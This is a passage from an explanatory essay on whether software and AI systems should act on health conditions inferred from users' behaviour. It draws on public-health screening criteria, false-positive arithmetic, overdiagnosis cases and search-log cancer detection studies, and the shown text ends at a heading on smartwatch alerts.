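# Should AI systems act on sensitive conditions they infer from users' behaviour?

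## What justifies screening people who did not ask for it

AI systems can infer things about people's health from data those people produce for other reasons. Suppose a woman of sixty writes letters every day with an assistant built into her keyboard software. Over a year, her typing slows and its rhythm grows uneven. The software's statistical model compares her typing with that of many other people and now estimates a raised probability that she has Parkinson's disease, a progressive disorder of movement. She has never mentioned her health. In *How data can help prevent overdiagnosis*, Capurro, Coghlan and Pires (2022) expect digital devices to turn signals such as changes in typing into early warnings of disease.

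Ambient inference here means concluding that a person has some condition from data produced for another purpose, without a test that the person asked for. It uses behavioural traces, which are records left by ordinary activity, such as search queries, messages, typing rhythm, and voice or pulse readings. The condition can be a disease or something else, such as pregnancy, distress or age. Whoever runs the software then has a guess about a user and has to do something with it, even if they only delete it.

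Public health has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Screening means looking for a condition in people who have not sought help for it, to find those who need a proper diagnosis. Some programmes have saved children from brain damage, but others have put healthy people through surgery and chemotherapy. That experience led to a set of criteria for deciding when screening is justified.

### The ten criteria and their revisions

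Wilson and Jungner (1968), in *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease*, wrote the list that most later ones start from. Wilson was a medical officer at the Ministry of Health in London; Jungner ran the clinical chemistry department of a hospital in Gothenburg. The World Health Organization commissioned their book at a time when infectious disease was receding in rich countries and slow chronic illness was taking its place, and when doctors were quarrelling over cervical smears and regular check-ups for executives. Early detection looked like an obviously good idea. The difficulty, as the two authors saw it, was that a programme has to bring people with hidden disease to treatment while sparing everyone else harm. In plain words, their criteria are these:

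1. The condition matters enough, to the person or the community, to be worth finding.
2. Doctors have an accepted treatment for it.
3. Clinics can deliver both the diagnosis and the treatment.
4. The condition has a silent or early stage that a test can recognise.
5. A suitable test exists.
6. People find the test acceptable.
7. Doctors understand how the condition develops, including how the silent stage turns into open illness.
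8. The people responsible have agreed whom to treat as a patient.
9. The cost of finding cases, with diagnosis and treatment counted in, is reasonable beside other medical spending.
10. The search for cases goes on over time and is more than a single campaign.

Wilson and Jungner thought the ability to treat was perhaps the most important of their ten screening criteria. They argued that telling someone about a condition brings no advantage, and may do harm, if earlier treatment does not improve it. Lung cancer was one of their examples. X-rays found tumours before patients noticed anything, but those patients fared little better, if at all, than people who came in later with symptoms. By this criterion, the case for telling the woman at the keyboard depends on whether starting treatment now would leave her better off than starting when she notices a stiff hand herself.

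Phenylketonuria is the standard example of a disease that justifies screening. Babies who inherit it cannot process phenylalanine, a substance in ordinary food, which builds up and damages the brain. *Newborn Screening for Primary Immunodeficiency Diseases* (King and Hammarström, 2017) recounts the early evidence. In 1956 two doctors described two children who started a low-phenylalanine diet at about the age of four and improved markedly but did not recover fully. The younger sibling of one of these children started the diet at eight weeks and developed normally. This evidence is thin by modern standards, but it is the right kind, because the same diet for the same disease had a far better result when it started earlier. Massachusetts began screening newborns in 1963, using dried blood from a heel prick. The disease affects only one to five babies in 10,000, according to *Neonatal and carrier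 screening for rare diseases* (Cornel, Rigter and colleagues, 2020), so a condition can be important enough to screen for even if it is rare.

The ten criteria in Wilson and Jungner's 1968 list do not require that a person agree to be screened, a gap that matters a great deal for software. The list does call for an acceptable test, which Wilson and Jungner took to mean one that involves little pain, undressing or blood and that people would be willing to take. A program that runs unnoticed on somebody's typing meets that standard, since the person has nothing to object to until the result arrives.

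In *Revisiting Wilson and Jungner in the genomic age*, Andermann, Blancquaert and colleagues (2008) reviewed more than fifty sets of screening criteria published in the forty years after Wilson and Jungner's original ten. New genetic tests were then arriving faster than governments could assess them. Most sets overlapped with the original, but the review drew ten additions from the newer material. A programme should answer a recognised need, define its objectives and target population beforehand, and rest on scientific evidence that it works. It should combine testing with education and clinical care, control quality, and plan its evaluation from the outset. It should ensure informed choice, confidentiality and respect for autonomy, give the whole target population fair access, and do more good than harm overall. Andermann and colleagues trace several of these additions to wider social changes,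 including medicine's move away from paternalism. They also report a persistent complaint that countries applying the original ten criteria to the same disease reach different decisions.

A decade later, *Consolidated principles for screening based on a systematic review and consensus process* (Dobrow, Hagens and colleagues, 2018) condensed 367 distinct principles from 41 sets into twelve. Eight of the twelve have a counterpart in Wilson and Jungner's 1968 list. The new ones include requirements that the whole programme be ethically acceptable and offer informed choice, that good evidence show its benefits exceed its harms, and that someone manage its quality. The expert panel that reviewed the twelve was small (18 people in the first round, 12 in the second), but none of its members found a principle missing. Wilson and Jungner had written at length about avoiding harm, but only the later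 lists made the balance of benefit and harm a separate condition that a programme must meet.

### Why an unrequested test needs stronger evidence

Suppose the woman goes to her doctor about a stiff hand and the doctor orders tests. A reasonable guess that the tests will improve her life is enough, and nobody expects the doctor to have proof. Ewart (2000), in *Primum Non Nocere and the Quality of Evidence*, explains why that guess would not be enough if the doctor had approached her.

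Ewart, a family physician, starts with who bears the harm. A patient with symptoms probably has something wrong, so any harm from testing falls on someone who is already ill and stands to gain. Almost everyone in a screened population is well, so most of the harm falls on healthy people, who have more to lose. Whoever initiates an action is also more responsible for its consequences than someone who responds to a request. Good news is worth less in screening too, because a person with no symptoms had no worry to relieve, whereas the patient with the stiff hand is relieved to hear that she does not have Parkinson's disease.

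Screening also makes consent harder. Most people understand that treating the sick carries some risk, but in Ewart's experience far fewer understand that screening can hurt them, because the test itself is usually trivial and the harm comes later, from the biopsies and operations that follow. They therefore need a fuller explanation than a patient who came in asking for help. Ewart says ordinary medicine can proceed on the balance of probabilities, as in a civil case, while screening needs proof beyond reasonable doubt, as in a criminal one. The British epidemiologists Archie Cochrane and Walter Holland had made the same demand in 1971, writing that a doctor who initiates screening should have "conclusive evidence that screening can alter the natural history of the disease" (reprinted in Evans, Thornton and Chalmers, *Testing Treatments*, 2011).

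One can object to this double standard, because a missed tumour is just as deadly whether or not the patient asked about it, and a planner who simply adds up lives has no reason to weigh the two situations differently. Ewart rejects that way of counting, though he accepts that the duty not to harm is not absolute. His argument covers only competent adults who are screened without coercion and for their own benefit, so it leaves open what to do about a child or someone who may be a danger to others. He also treats screening and ordinary investigation as two ends of a continuum. Someone who types a question about a stiff hand into a search engine has partly asked to be investigated, and so falls somewhere between the two.

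### How often a flag is right

Even a very accurate test can be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Four quantities explain how.

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the system leaves unflagged. The base rate is the share of the population examined that has the condition. The positive predictive value, which is what a flagged person would want to know, is the share of flagged people who have the condition. It follows from the other three:

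positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The top line counts the true flags. The bottom line adds the false positives, meaning flags on people who do not have the condition.

Suppose a system with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity screens a million users for a condition that affects 1 person in 10,000. A hundred of them have the condition, and the system flags 99 of those. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900, or 9,999 people. Of the 10,098 flags, 99 are correct, which is just under 1%. The share is this low mainly because the condition is rare, and it would be higher if the same system screened for a more common condition.

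| Base rate | True flags per million people | False flags per million people | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 99,000 | 9,000 | 92% |

When the condition is rare, better sensitivity hardly helps. Even if the system caught all hundred people who have it, only about 1% of flags would be correct. Higher specificity helps far more. At 99.99%, false flags fall to about a hundred, and about half of all flags are correct.

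Improving one of the two measures usually worsens the other, because both depend on the cut-off chosen. Wilson and Jungner illustrate this with a blood test for haemoglobin given to a hundred women, twenty of them anaemic. A generous cut-off finds 19 of the 20 but wrongly flags 10 healthy women, while a strict one wrongly flags only 2 but misses 5 of the anaemic women. For medical screening, they recommended tolerating a fairly high rate of false positives in order to miss very few cases. That advice is easy to accept when one woman in five has the condition, but applying it to a million users and a rare disease produces tens of thousands of false flags.

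If a disease affects 1 in 10,000 people, a flag that is right 1% of the time is still informative, because it raises a person's probability of having the disease to about 1 in 100. Phenylketonuria is about that rare, and screening for it is worthwhile because a second test soon separates the true flags from the false ones, and because a missed case leads to brain damage. Low predictive value becomes a serious objection when no quick second test exists, or when someone acts on the flag before that test is done.

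Nobody yet knows the specificity of most ambient inference well enough to do this calculation. *Smartphone-Based Digital Phenotyping Across Health Conditions* (Dumas, Hokayem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 65 studies that used only a phone's own sensors to detect or track conditions from depression and schizophrenia to alcohol use, sleep apnoea and Parkinson's disease. The median study had 52 participants and lasted eight weeks. Only nine studies checked their results against a clinician's diagnosis; most relied on questionnaires. Fifty people are too few to measure specificity well. If a study tested fifty healthy volunteers and flagged none of them, the true false-positive rate could still be almost 6% at the usual level of statistical confidence, which would mean some 58,000 false alarms in a million users.

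### Overdiagnosis and its digital form

Overdiagnosis occurs when a system correctly detects a condition that would never have harmed the person. For example, a tumour may grow so slowly that the person would have died of something else, decades later, without knowing about it. A better test can expose a false positive, but in a case of overdiagnosis it only confirms that the condition is there. The positive predictive value in the table above therefore includes every overdiagnosed person as a correct flag.

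Breast screening produces both errors. On the trial evidence that Evans and colleagues reviewed, if 2,000 women attend regularly for ten years, about 200 have a false alarm, ten are treated for a cancer that would never have troubled them, and one avoids dying of breast cancer. Mammography remains one of the most disputed subjects in screening. Neuroblastoma screening in infants is a clearer case, and researchers have measured its effects unusually well.

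In 1985 Japan began testing all infants at six months for neuroblastoma, a rare cancer of the nerve cells in young children. After twenty years, Evans and colleagues write, there was no evidence that fewer children were dying of the disease. It had looked ideal for screening because children diagnosed before their first birthday did better than those diagnosed later, and a cheap test on urine from a wet nappy could detect nine cases in ten. In its first three years the programme found 337 cases, and 97% of those children were alive in 1990.

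Part of the explanation is that neuroblastoma sometimes vanishes without treatment. A single test at six months mostly catches slow tumours, because fast ones cause a swollen abdomen that brings the child to a doctor anyway. The programme was therefore mostly finding children who would have done well without it. The early Japanese studies also made screening look better by measuring survival from the date of diagnosis, since an earlier diagnosis lengthens that span even if the child dies on the same day. When an Australian specialist recalculated survival from the date of birth, the advantage disappeared, and New South Wales dropped its plans for a similar programme. Studies covering about three million children in Canada and Germany then found no benefit from screening, and found that some infants had undergone needless surgery and chemotherapy. Japan ended its screening programme in 2004.

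No doctor could have identified which children the programme had harmed. The 2025 review *Do health professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening* explains that doctors cannot tell a harmless case from a dangerous one at the time of an early diagnosis, so they manage them all alike. Overdiagnosis becomes visible only when somebody compares a screened population with an unscreened one over many years. Wilson and Jungner warned that once early treatment becomes normal practice, withholding it from a comparison group looks unethical and the trial never takes place. A company that switches on a detection feature for all its users at once also has no comparison group.

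Capurro and colleagues, of the University of Melbourne, extend the argument to what they call digital screening, which means running algorithms over data from phones, watches, keyboards and social networks to identify people at risk. They write that overdiagnosis is most common when doctors look for disease in people without symptoms, especially healthier people, and that more sensitive tests make it worse. Digital devices increase sensitivity and reach healthier people. The result would be digital overdiagnosis, in which a growing number of people have a correct but useless diagnosis because of something in their data.

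Their proposed remedy uses more data. Researchers would follow the records of many patients over long periods, identify the groups whom a given disease never seriously affects, and narrow its definition to exclude them. In a pilot with American hospital records, the team trained an algorithm to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Among the patients whom it flagged and who later met the official definition, almost 5% had followed a course that looked identical to that of patients who never developed sepsis. That result is suggestive, but it comes from closely monitored hospital patients, so it is little help in estimating how often a keyboard or a watch would overdiagnose people. The warning relies on an analogy with medical screening, which is strong because overdiagnosis requires only a sensitive detector and a condition that often stays harmless. The remedy looks less promising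 outside hospitals, since a company that knows how people type seldom learns what later happened to their health.

Distress and low mood raise another difficulty, which Wilson and Jungner had met with blood pressure and blood sugar. All of these vary continuously across a population, with no gap between the ill and the well, so the cut-off determines who counts as ill. By one common definition at the time, about 13% of adults in England and Wales would have had diabetes. Wilson and Jungner saw no case for alerting people with borderline results until trials had shown that treating them did some good. Much the same applies to people whose misery would have lifted by itself within two weeks, and chatbots must encounter many of them.

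### What changes when nobody orders a test

Ordinary screening begins with an invitation. Evans and colleagues consider even the invitation an intervention, because a person who declines may keep wondering whether she chose rightly. Ambient inference avoids causing that doubt, but only because it doesn't offer people the choice. *Data mining for health* (Martinez-Martin, Insel and colleagues, 2018), by a team from Stanford University and Mindstrong Health, a company in the field, explains that once someone has installed the app or put on the device, it gathers data as they go about their day. If people agree to this at all, their agreement is often buried in dense terms and conditions. Many would not recognise the timing of their keystrokes as data, let alone as health data.

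A mammogram happens on a set date, so a nurse can explain beforehand what the result may lead to. A model that checks every message tests people indefinitely, with no set occasion for that explanation. Repeated testing also produces more false alarms. If a system wrongly flagged 1% of healthy people each month and the errors were independent, it would flag about 11% of them at least once in a year. Real errors cluster on the same people, so the true figure would be lower, but those people would be wrongly flagged repeatedly.

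Software can also examine a person for many conditions at once. Cornel and colleagues describe a similar change in newborn screening, where new laboratory machines turned a test for one disease into a panel that now covers more than fifty in some programmes. If each of fifty tests had 99% specificity and erred independently, about 40% of healthy people would receive at least one false flag. Newborn programmes limit false flags by debating each disease before adding it. A general-purpose chatbot can pick up signs of pregnancy, mania or dementia in the same conversation although nobody decided that it should look for them, so no committee has asked whether those conditions meet the criteria for screening.

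Finally, the operator is not a clinician. Wilson and Jungner thought that a family doctor could handle a doubtful result safely by noting it, saying nothing and monitoring the patient, whose circumstances the doctor knew. They urged much more care in public schemes that send results to strangers. A software company is even less like a family doctor than those schemes are. It usually fails the third criterion, because it has no clinic to send people to, and the eighth, because it has no agreed policy on who counts as a patient. The main American health privacy law covers information gathered in health care, and typing rhythm on a consumer device generally falls outside it. Martinez-Martin and colleagues ask whether a consumer app that detects a high risk of suicide has the same duty to report it as a medical professional would, but they leave the question open.

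Most of these differences are reasons for caution, but one is a reason against it. A screening committee decides whether to look for a condition. With ambient inference, a system may already have detected signs of one while doing something the user wanted, so the remaining decision is what to do about them. Saying nothing also has consequences, and if the evidence is strong and the illness treatable, it needs a justification just as speaking up does.

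### Seven possible responses

An operator whose system has come to suspect something about a user can do one of seven things, or several together. For the woman at the keyboard they look like this:

1. Discard the inference. The system neither stores it nor uses it.
2. Adapt silently. The keyboard enlarges its keys and forgives double taps, and nobody explains why.
3. Ask. The assistant puts an open question to her, such as whether typing has become harder lately, and she decides how much to say.
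4. Give general information. She sees a page on the common causes of stiff or slow hands and when to see a doctor, with no claim about her in particular.
5. Tell her. A message states that her typing resembles that of people with early Parkinson's disease.
6. Restrict the service. The company limits what she can do with it, for instance by requiring a second confirmation before she sends a payment.
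7. Alert someone else. The company sends word to her daughter, her doctor or the authorities, which makes it a third-party alert.

Telling her is the response closest to what screening programmes do. It gives a diagnosis to someone who has not asked for one and is nobody's patient, and it may also override her right not to know about her own health. General information avoids most of these problems, provided that people the system has not flagged see it too. If only flagged users see the page on stiff hands, anyone who works out why it appeared has in effect been given a diagnosis.

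The harm done by a false positive depends on how the operator responds. In the worked example, where the predictive value is 1%, an operator that asks users about their health puts a slightly odd question to 99 healthy people for every one who is ill. An operator that alerts relatives wrongly tells 99 families that one of them is ill for every family it alerts correctly. Silent adaptation is tempting because it does almost no harm to a healthy user, but she is also least likely to discover it and so least able to correct it.

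## Search engines that detect signs of cancer in queries

People often search for a symptom online before they mention it to a doctor. Someone with pancreatic cancer may look up indigestion in March, stomach pain in May and yellow skin in July without connecting them, but the search company has a record of all three queries. In 2016, researchers working with Microsoft, which owns Bing, published two studies of whether a statistical model could detect cancer from such queries early enough to help.

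### Finding patients in anonymous logs

*Screening for Pancreatic Adenocarcinoma using Signals from Web Search Logs* (Paparrizos, White and Horvitz, 2016) used logs that held queries, clicks, times and a random identifier for each browser, but no names or medical records. The researchers did not know which searchers had cancer, so they looked for people who reported a diagnosis in a query.

The researchers started with 9.2 million American users who had searched for pancreatic cancer or its symptoms between October 2013 and May 2015. They removed people with too little search history to study, and people who made more than a fifth of their searches about health, since those were probably professionals. Among the users who had searched for the cancer by name, 3,203 had typed something like "just diagnosed with pancreatic cancer". The cases were the 1,072 of these who had looked up at least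 one symptom beforehand. About three million users who had looked up symptoms, but never the cancer itself, were treated as not having it.

The researchers then gave the model each case's searches up to a week before the announcement, and it learned which patterns set the cases apart. The number of different symptoms a person had looked up mattered most. The order of the searches also mattered. A search for back pain lowered the score, because back pain is common and has many causes, but a search for back pain followed by one for yellow skin or eyes raised it. The model also used each person's age and sex, which other Bing software had guessed from their activity.

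In the weeks after the announcements, over 40% of the cases searched for treatments, many by technical names, compared with 0.5% of the comparison group at any time. This is decent evidence that most of the cancers were real. The searches do not establish when a doctor made the diagnosis. Some histories may also have mixed the searches of a whole household, because the identifier belonged to a machine.

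White and Horvitz (2016), in *Evaluation of the Feasibility of Screening Patients for Early Signs*, applied the same method to lung cancer, with 5,443 cases among 4.8 million people who had searched for symptoms. Their model used information that users had not typed, such as an estimate, based on the browser's location, of how many old houses stood nearby. Older houses may lack protection against radon, a gas that causes lung cancer. The estimated chances that a user was male and poor were among the most informative risk factors, and served as stand-ins for smoking.

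### How many warnings would be right

Both teams set very strict cut-offs because the cancers are rare. Their reported rates imply these counts:

| Cancer | False-positive rate | Cases flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreas | 1 in 100,000 | 52 of 1,072 | 30 | 63% |
| Pancreas | 1 in 10,000 | 89 of 1,072 | 303 | 23% |
| Pancreas | 1 in 1,000 | 185 of 1,072 | 3,025 | 6% |
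| Lung | 1 in 100,000 | 179 of 5,443 | 48 | 79% |
| Lung | 1 in 1,000 | about 3,100 of 5,443 | about 4,800 | 39% |

At the strictest setting most warnings would be right, but the pancreatic model would miss 95% of the cases and the lung model 97%.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer thought the published figures were easy to misunderstand. In *Can search engine data predict pancreatic cancer?* (2017), he imagined 100,000 users, ten of whom have the disease without knowing it. If the system catches 10% of cases and wrongly flags 1 person in 10,000, it flags one patient and about ten healthy people, so about one warning in eleven is right. This is lower than the 63% in the table partly because he chose a looser cut-off, and partly because he considered users in general, whereas the study covered people already searching for symptoms, about 1 in 2,800 of whom had the disease. With his base rate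 and the strictest cut-off, about one warning in three would be right.

The choice of comparison group may also have made the model look more accurate than it was. The group left out all users who had searched for pancreatic cancer without announcing a diagnosis, including the anxious healthy people who are hardest to tell from patients. The model performed similarly on separate logs that included such users, but its performance fell when the researchers also counted them as healthy during training.

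Both models identified some cases months before the announcement. Among 337 people with long enough histories, the pancreatic model at its strictest setting identified 24 one week ahead and 22 as early as 21 weeks ahead. The lung model, at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, identified 57% of cases a week ahead and 39% a year ahead.

It is unclear whether earlier warnings would save lives. Paparrizos and colleagues point out that pancreatic cancer can progress from its first stage to its last in little over a year, so five months' notice might allow surgeons to remove a tumour that would otherwise become inoperable. Even with that operation, fewer than a quarter of patients live five years. The researchers suggest that such screening could raise five-year survival. Gigerenzer objects that earlier diagnosis raises survival measured from diagnosis even if nobody lives longer, which is the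 error that misled the Japanese neuroblastoma programme. Neither search-log study measured deaths, so neither could show that the warnings would meet Wilson and Jungner's requirement that treatment work better when it starts earlier.

### Tests against confirmed diagnoses

Later researchers used hospital records instead of the announcements. Barcroft, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2024), in *Using online search activity for earlier detection of gynaecological malignancy*, recruited women referred to a London hospital with suspected cancer. The women gave written consent and downloaded their own Google histories. Of the 235 in the final analysis, 61 had cancer, mostly of the ovary.

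Researchers usually judge such a model by its area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen patient a higher score than a randomly chosen person without the disease. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The Bing models had scored 0.90 for pancreatic cancer and 0.95 for lung cancer. The London model scored 0.64 on searches that ended a year before the referral and 0.74 on searches that ended 60 days before it. The team got its highest figure, 0.82, after dropping 82 women who had not searched for any health condition and adjusting the result upwards for the smaller sample.

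At one setting the London model found 36% of the cancers and wrongly flagged 8% of the other women, a false-positive rate 8,000 times the strictest one in the Bing studies. The rate was higher partly because the task was harder: all the women had symptoms, so the model had to separate cancer from benign illness. Barcroft and colleagues argue that comparing patients with healthy people had probably made earlier results too optimistic. In their clinic, where a quarter of the women had cancer, those rates would yield about 22 correct flags and 14 false ones. Among a million women of whom 1 in 1,000 had cancer, the same rates would yield 360 correct flags and about 80,000 false ones. The team also acknowledges that two large randomised trials screened women for ovarian cancer with scans and a blood test, and neither reduced deaths.

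The evidence in the wider literature is no stronger. The *Systematic review of health research using internet search data*, which covers work up to March 2024, found 23 studies that used individuals' searches to detect or predict illness. The reviewers rated every diagnostic or predictive study "high" or "unclear" for risk of bias or for concerns about applicability, meaning how well its results would carry over to the people and setting in question. The AUC ranged from under 0.53 for coeliac disease, hardly better than guessing, to over 0.99 for an impending stroke. *Harnessing Internet Search Data as a Potential Tool for Medical Diagnosis* (Downing, Tramontozzi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 studies and called the field nascent.

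Recent projects are rebuilding these models on better data. Early cancer detection was on the agenda when Google and a British research programme met in June 2025, according to Smart Data Research UK's *Unlocking the Potential of Internet Search Data for Health & Social Science Research* (2025). That September, a London ethics committee approved a study of searches made in the two years before a lung cancer diagnosis. The Health Research Authority's *Online search in earlier detection of lung cancers* (2025) puts the likely number of participants at about 400, all from an existing study that screens Londoners with a history of smoking. The new study should settle whether the signal still appears when searches are matched to confirmed diagnoses. A decision to warn people would also require a trial in which some users receive warnings, others do not, and researchers compare how long the two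 groups live.

### Advertisements that learn whom to reach

In *Screening for cancer using a learning Internet advertising system*, Elad Yom-Tov (2018), a Microsoft researcher in Israel, tried a different way to find undiagnosed patients. When a shop reports to an online advertising system that a visitor has bought something, the system looks for more people like that visitor. Yom-Tov replaced the sale with a worrying score on a medical questionnaire.

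He bought advertisements that appeared when people searched for phrases such as "signs of lung cancer" or "breast cancer quiz". The advertisements had titles like "Worried you have it?" and linked to a questionnaire based on British guidance for family doctors. People with high scores were advised to see a doctor immediately. Everyone else was told that symptoms like theirs do not usually point to cancer, but to see a doctor if the symptoms continued or worried them.

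The first experiment, on Bing, checked whether past searches could predict the score. For 308 people the AUC was 0.66 across breast, colon and lung cancer together. Separately it was 0.74 for colon cancer, 0.56 for lung cancer and 0.50 for breast cancer, so for breast cancer the searches predicted nothing. The second experiment ran on Google for four weeks in 2018, and this time the advertising system received a signal whenever a consenting visitor scored high. It showed the advertisements to 70,586 people, of whom 6,484 clicked and 1,049 finished the questionnaire. The share with high scores rose from almost nothing to about 11% in the last ten days. (Yom-Tov describes this in one place as a share of those who clicked and in another as a share of those who finished, which makes a large difference.)

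The system evidently learned something, but it may not have learned to detect cancer. A high score means that a doctor should investigate, and Yom-Tov did not follow anyone through to a diagnosis. The system may also have learned to identify people who complete questionnaires. Everyone who saw the advertisements had already asked about cancer. Yom-Tov excluded people who had searched only for symptoms, because an advertisement might frighten them needlessly, but they are the people who would learn something new from a warning.

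### Five ways of telling the user

In 2020 Yom-Tov took up the ethics of such warnings with Yuval Cherlow, a rabbi at the Tzohar Rabbinical Organization in Israel. Yom-Tov and Cherlow (2020), in *Ethical Challenges and Opportunities Associated With the Ability to Perform Medical Screening*, suppose that a search engine has come to suspect an illness in an anonymous user, and compare five ways of passing this on:

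1. A prominent notice. The suspicion appears in a conspicuous place on the screen.
2. Altered results. A user who searches for "constant thirst" and whom the model suspects of having diabetes sees more pages about diabetes than other people do.
3. Advertisements. A person who asks "do I have diabetes?" sees an offer of help, and a click leads to a questionnaire.
4. Opt-in alerts. The search engine asks new users whether they want health warnings, and sends none unless they say yes.
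5. A dedicated service. People sign up, perhaps with a medical provider, and hand over their searches continuously in exchange for alerts.

The notice is clear and people can act on it at once, but Yom-Tov and Cherlow would reserve it for the most extreme situations, such as an expressed intention to die by suicide. Search engines already display a helpline number to people who search for ways to kill themselves. They argue that for other conditions, a notice intrudes on privacy and autonomy and may do more harm than good.

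They rate the dedicated service highest for consent and autonomy, but consider it less useful to the public as a whole because they expect only a minority to join, mostly from the richer parts of society. They think the other three methods strike the right balance, "especially the one using advertisements", because they force nothing on anyone and reach people who would never register for a service.

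Altered results fit that description poorly. They are a silent adaptation, and a user who does not know that the results have changed cannot decide whether to accept the help. Yom-Tov and Cherlow suggest, however, that users might not see altered results as a major change, since search engines already tailor results to a person's location.

Yom-Tov and Cherlow's case against opt-in alerts is mostly practical. A consent form is awkward to design, and it burdens people who browse privately, because the search engine would keep treating them as new users. They also note that most people click through pop-ups without reading them. That is a serious objection to a form that switches monitoring on by default, but their proposed form leaves it off, so a user who clicked carelessly would usually miss only a possible warning. White and Horvitz had also suggested that health-conscious people might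 volunteer for alerts. The main drawback of opt-in alerts is that they would reach fewer people, but that is a weak reason to accept poorer consent until someone shows that the warnings save lives.

Yom-Tov works for Microsoft, as the article discloses. He developed the method favoured in the article, which runs on products that search companies already sell. These interests are a reason to examine the preference for it closely, though they do not make the argument wrong.

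### Whether a click is informed consent

Yom-Tov and Cherlow found that in a sample of about 116 million search engine users, only 0.05%, or some 58,000 people, opened the terms of use in a month. They conclude that using a search engine can hardly count as informed consent in the medical sense. But they say that choosing to click on an appropriately phrased advertisement "should be considered informed consent".

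A click shows some willingness to hear more. In *This ad may save your life* (2020), Yom-Tov argues that offering help and letting people choose whether to take it overcomes many of the ethical problems of unsolicited diagnosis. Someone who searches for "lung cancer quiz" and clicks on an offer of one has asked about the disease and agreed to receive an answer. People who would rather not know can ignore the offer.

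The person clicking does not know how the system chose them. Once it has learned from earlier visitors, it decides whom to show the advertisement to partly by how closely they resemble people with worrying scores, and the text "Worried you have it?" does not mention this. The click also comes after the system has examined the person's behaviour, so it can't authorise that examination and is at most consent to see the next page.

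In Yom-Tov's own experiments, visitors had to agree to take part at the start of the questionnaire and again after seeing their result, and he included only those who agreed both times. In a later trial of Facebook advertisements in Indonesia, *Can social media encourage diabetes self-screenings?*, the page that opened after the click also asked for informed consent. In the Google experiment, 55% of those who clicked never began the questionnaire, and nearly two-thirds of those who began did not finish, which suggests that clicking involves little commitment.

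A search company could avoid most of this by showing the questionnaire to everyone who asks whether they have a particular cancer. The offer would then imply nothing about the person who saw it. Yom-Tov's system had to choose among these people because its budget was 15 dollars a day, but a company that owns the search engine has no such limit. It would need a model only to reach people who have not asked, and these experiments provide no evidence about them.

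Evidence on what users want is mixed, and most of it concerns research. Yom-Tov and Cherlow cite a survey in which 53% of people would pay to have their search data analysed, even if only society benefited. The systematic review found that between 20% and 70% of people agree when researchers ask for their real search histories. For *Acceptability of Sharing Internet Browsing History for Cancer Research* (2026), Gradwell, Ramasawmy and colleagues interviewed 20 people in England, half of whom had had cancer. They worried most that someone would use the data for a purpose they had not agreed to. They trusted universities and the National Health Service much more than companies, and several wanted a filter that would share only their health searches. Willingness to help researchers on such terms is weak evidence of whether people want their search engine to warn them of a tumour.

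### The stranger's mole and the unexpected gene

Yom-Tov and Cherlow use two comparisons from medical ethics to consider whether a company may stay silent when it has good reason to think that a user is ill.

In the standard example of unsolicited diagnosis, a dermatologist in a lift notices a mole on a stranger and thinks it is probably cancerous. The stranger is not a patient and has not asked for an opinion. Some ethicists conclude that the doctor has a duty to speak anyway, especially if the condition needs urgent treatment, but must consider the harm that speaking might do. A search company is in a partly similar position. It may know something important that the user does not, it could tell them in a few words, and the user could die if it says nothing.

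But the dermatologist is an expert looking at the mole itself, and another doctor can soon examine it and remove it if necessary. A search company knows only that one person's queries statistically resemble other people's. The dermatologist can also speak quietly, see how the stranger reacts and answer questions, while whoever uses the computer next may read a message left on the screen. Most importantly, the dermatologist was not searching for cancer. A company that trains a model to find pancreatic cancer and runs it on millions of people resembles a doctor who installs cameras in every lift in the country. Both are running screening programmes and should give the public the evidence that such programmes require.

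The comparison works best for the case Yom-Tov and Cherlow accept, a notice shown to people who search for a way to die. These people have stated the danger plainly, so the search engine has to infer very little. The need is also urgent, and a helpline can respond at once.

The other comparison is with incidental findings in genetics, such as when researchers studying one hereditary disease discover that a volunteer's DNA sample has a mutation that causes another. According to Yom-Tov and Cherlow, geneticists usually look only for mutations that are common, that a person can understand without much knowledge of genetics, and whose discovery could save a life. If they find one, they tell the volunteer to see a genetic counsellor. They don't give advice themselves, because they aren't qualified to and because a duty to do so would make much research impossible.

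A search company could adopt much of this practice. It could decide in advance on a short list of conditions worth mentioning, and refer people to a doctor without attempting a diagnosis. Pancreatic cancer would be hard to justify including, because treatment can do little even for people whose cancer is found early.

Unlike volunteers in medical research, people using a search engine do not know that someone will examine their data for medical purposes, as Yom-Tov and Cherlow admit. They reply that volunteers also often fail to foresee other findings, and that the public will come to understand what search data can reveal. The first reply only partly answers the objection, because volunteers have at least agreed to some kind of medical examination. The second is a prediction, so it does not show that people whose searches a company is analysing now have consented.

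For research, Yom-Tov and Cherlow recommend anonymised data and approval from an ethics committee acting on behalf of users. They call this solution imperfect because no committee can easily represent people from many countries with different norms. Anonymity protects users from exposure and usually means that researchers don't have to decide whom to inform. The search company may still have to decide, because it can display a message in a particular browser without learning whose it is.

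### People who assume they are being watched over

Warnings can also harm people who never receive one. Yom-Tov and Cherlow fear that if users learn that a search engine looks for signs of disease, some will take the absence of a warning as good news and put off seeing a doctor even when they think they should. They think this is especially likely with a dedicated service, because people join it to get alerts.

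The lack of a warning from these models would be very weak evidence that a person does not have cancer. At its strictest setting, the pancreatic model missed 1,020 of 1,072 people with the disease, all of whom had searched for symptoms. Yom-Tov and Cherlow use an estimate that only about 16% of people search for symptoms before a diagnosis. In the London study, 35% of the women had not searched for any health condition, although all of them were ill enough for a doctor to refer them to hospital. If a company makes the cut-off stricter to avoid frightening healthy people, more sick people will get no warning, and some of them may believe that they have been checked.

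Yom-Tov and Cherlow suggest that when a service expects to be unable to screen users who seldom search for anything relevant, it should tell them so. That would help those users, but not people who do make relevant searches and are still missed by the model. The article does not report how often people would delay a visit to the doctor. Smartwatches, which many people wear partly to monitor their health, have since made it easier to test whether such delays happen.

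## Smartwatch alerts for irregular heartbeat and high blood pressure

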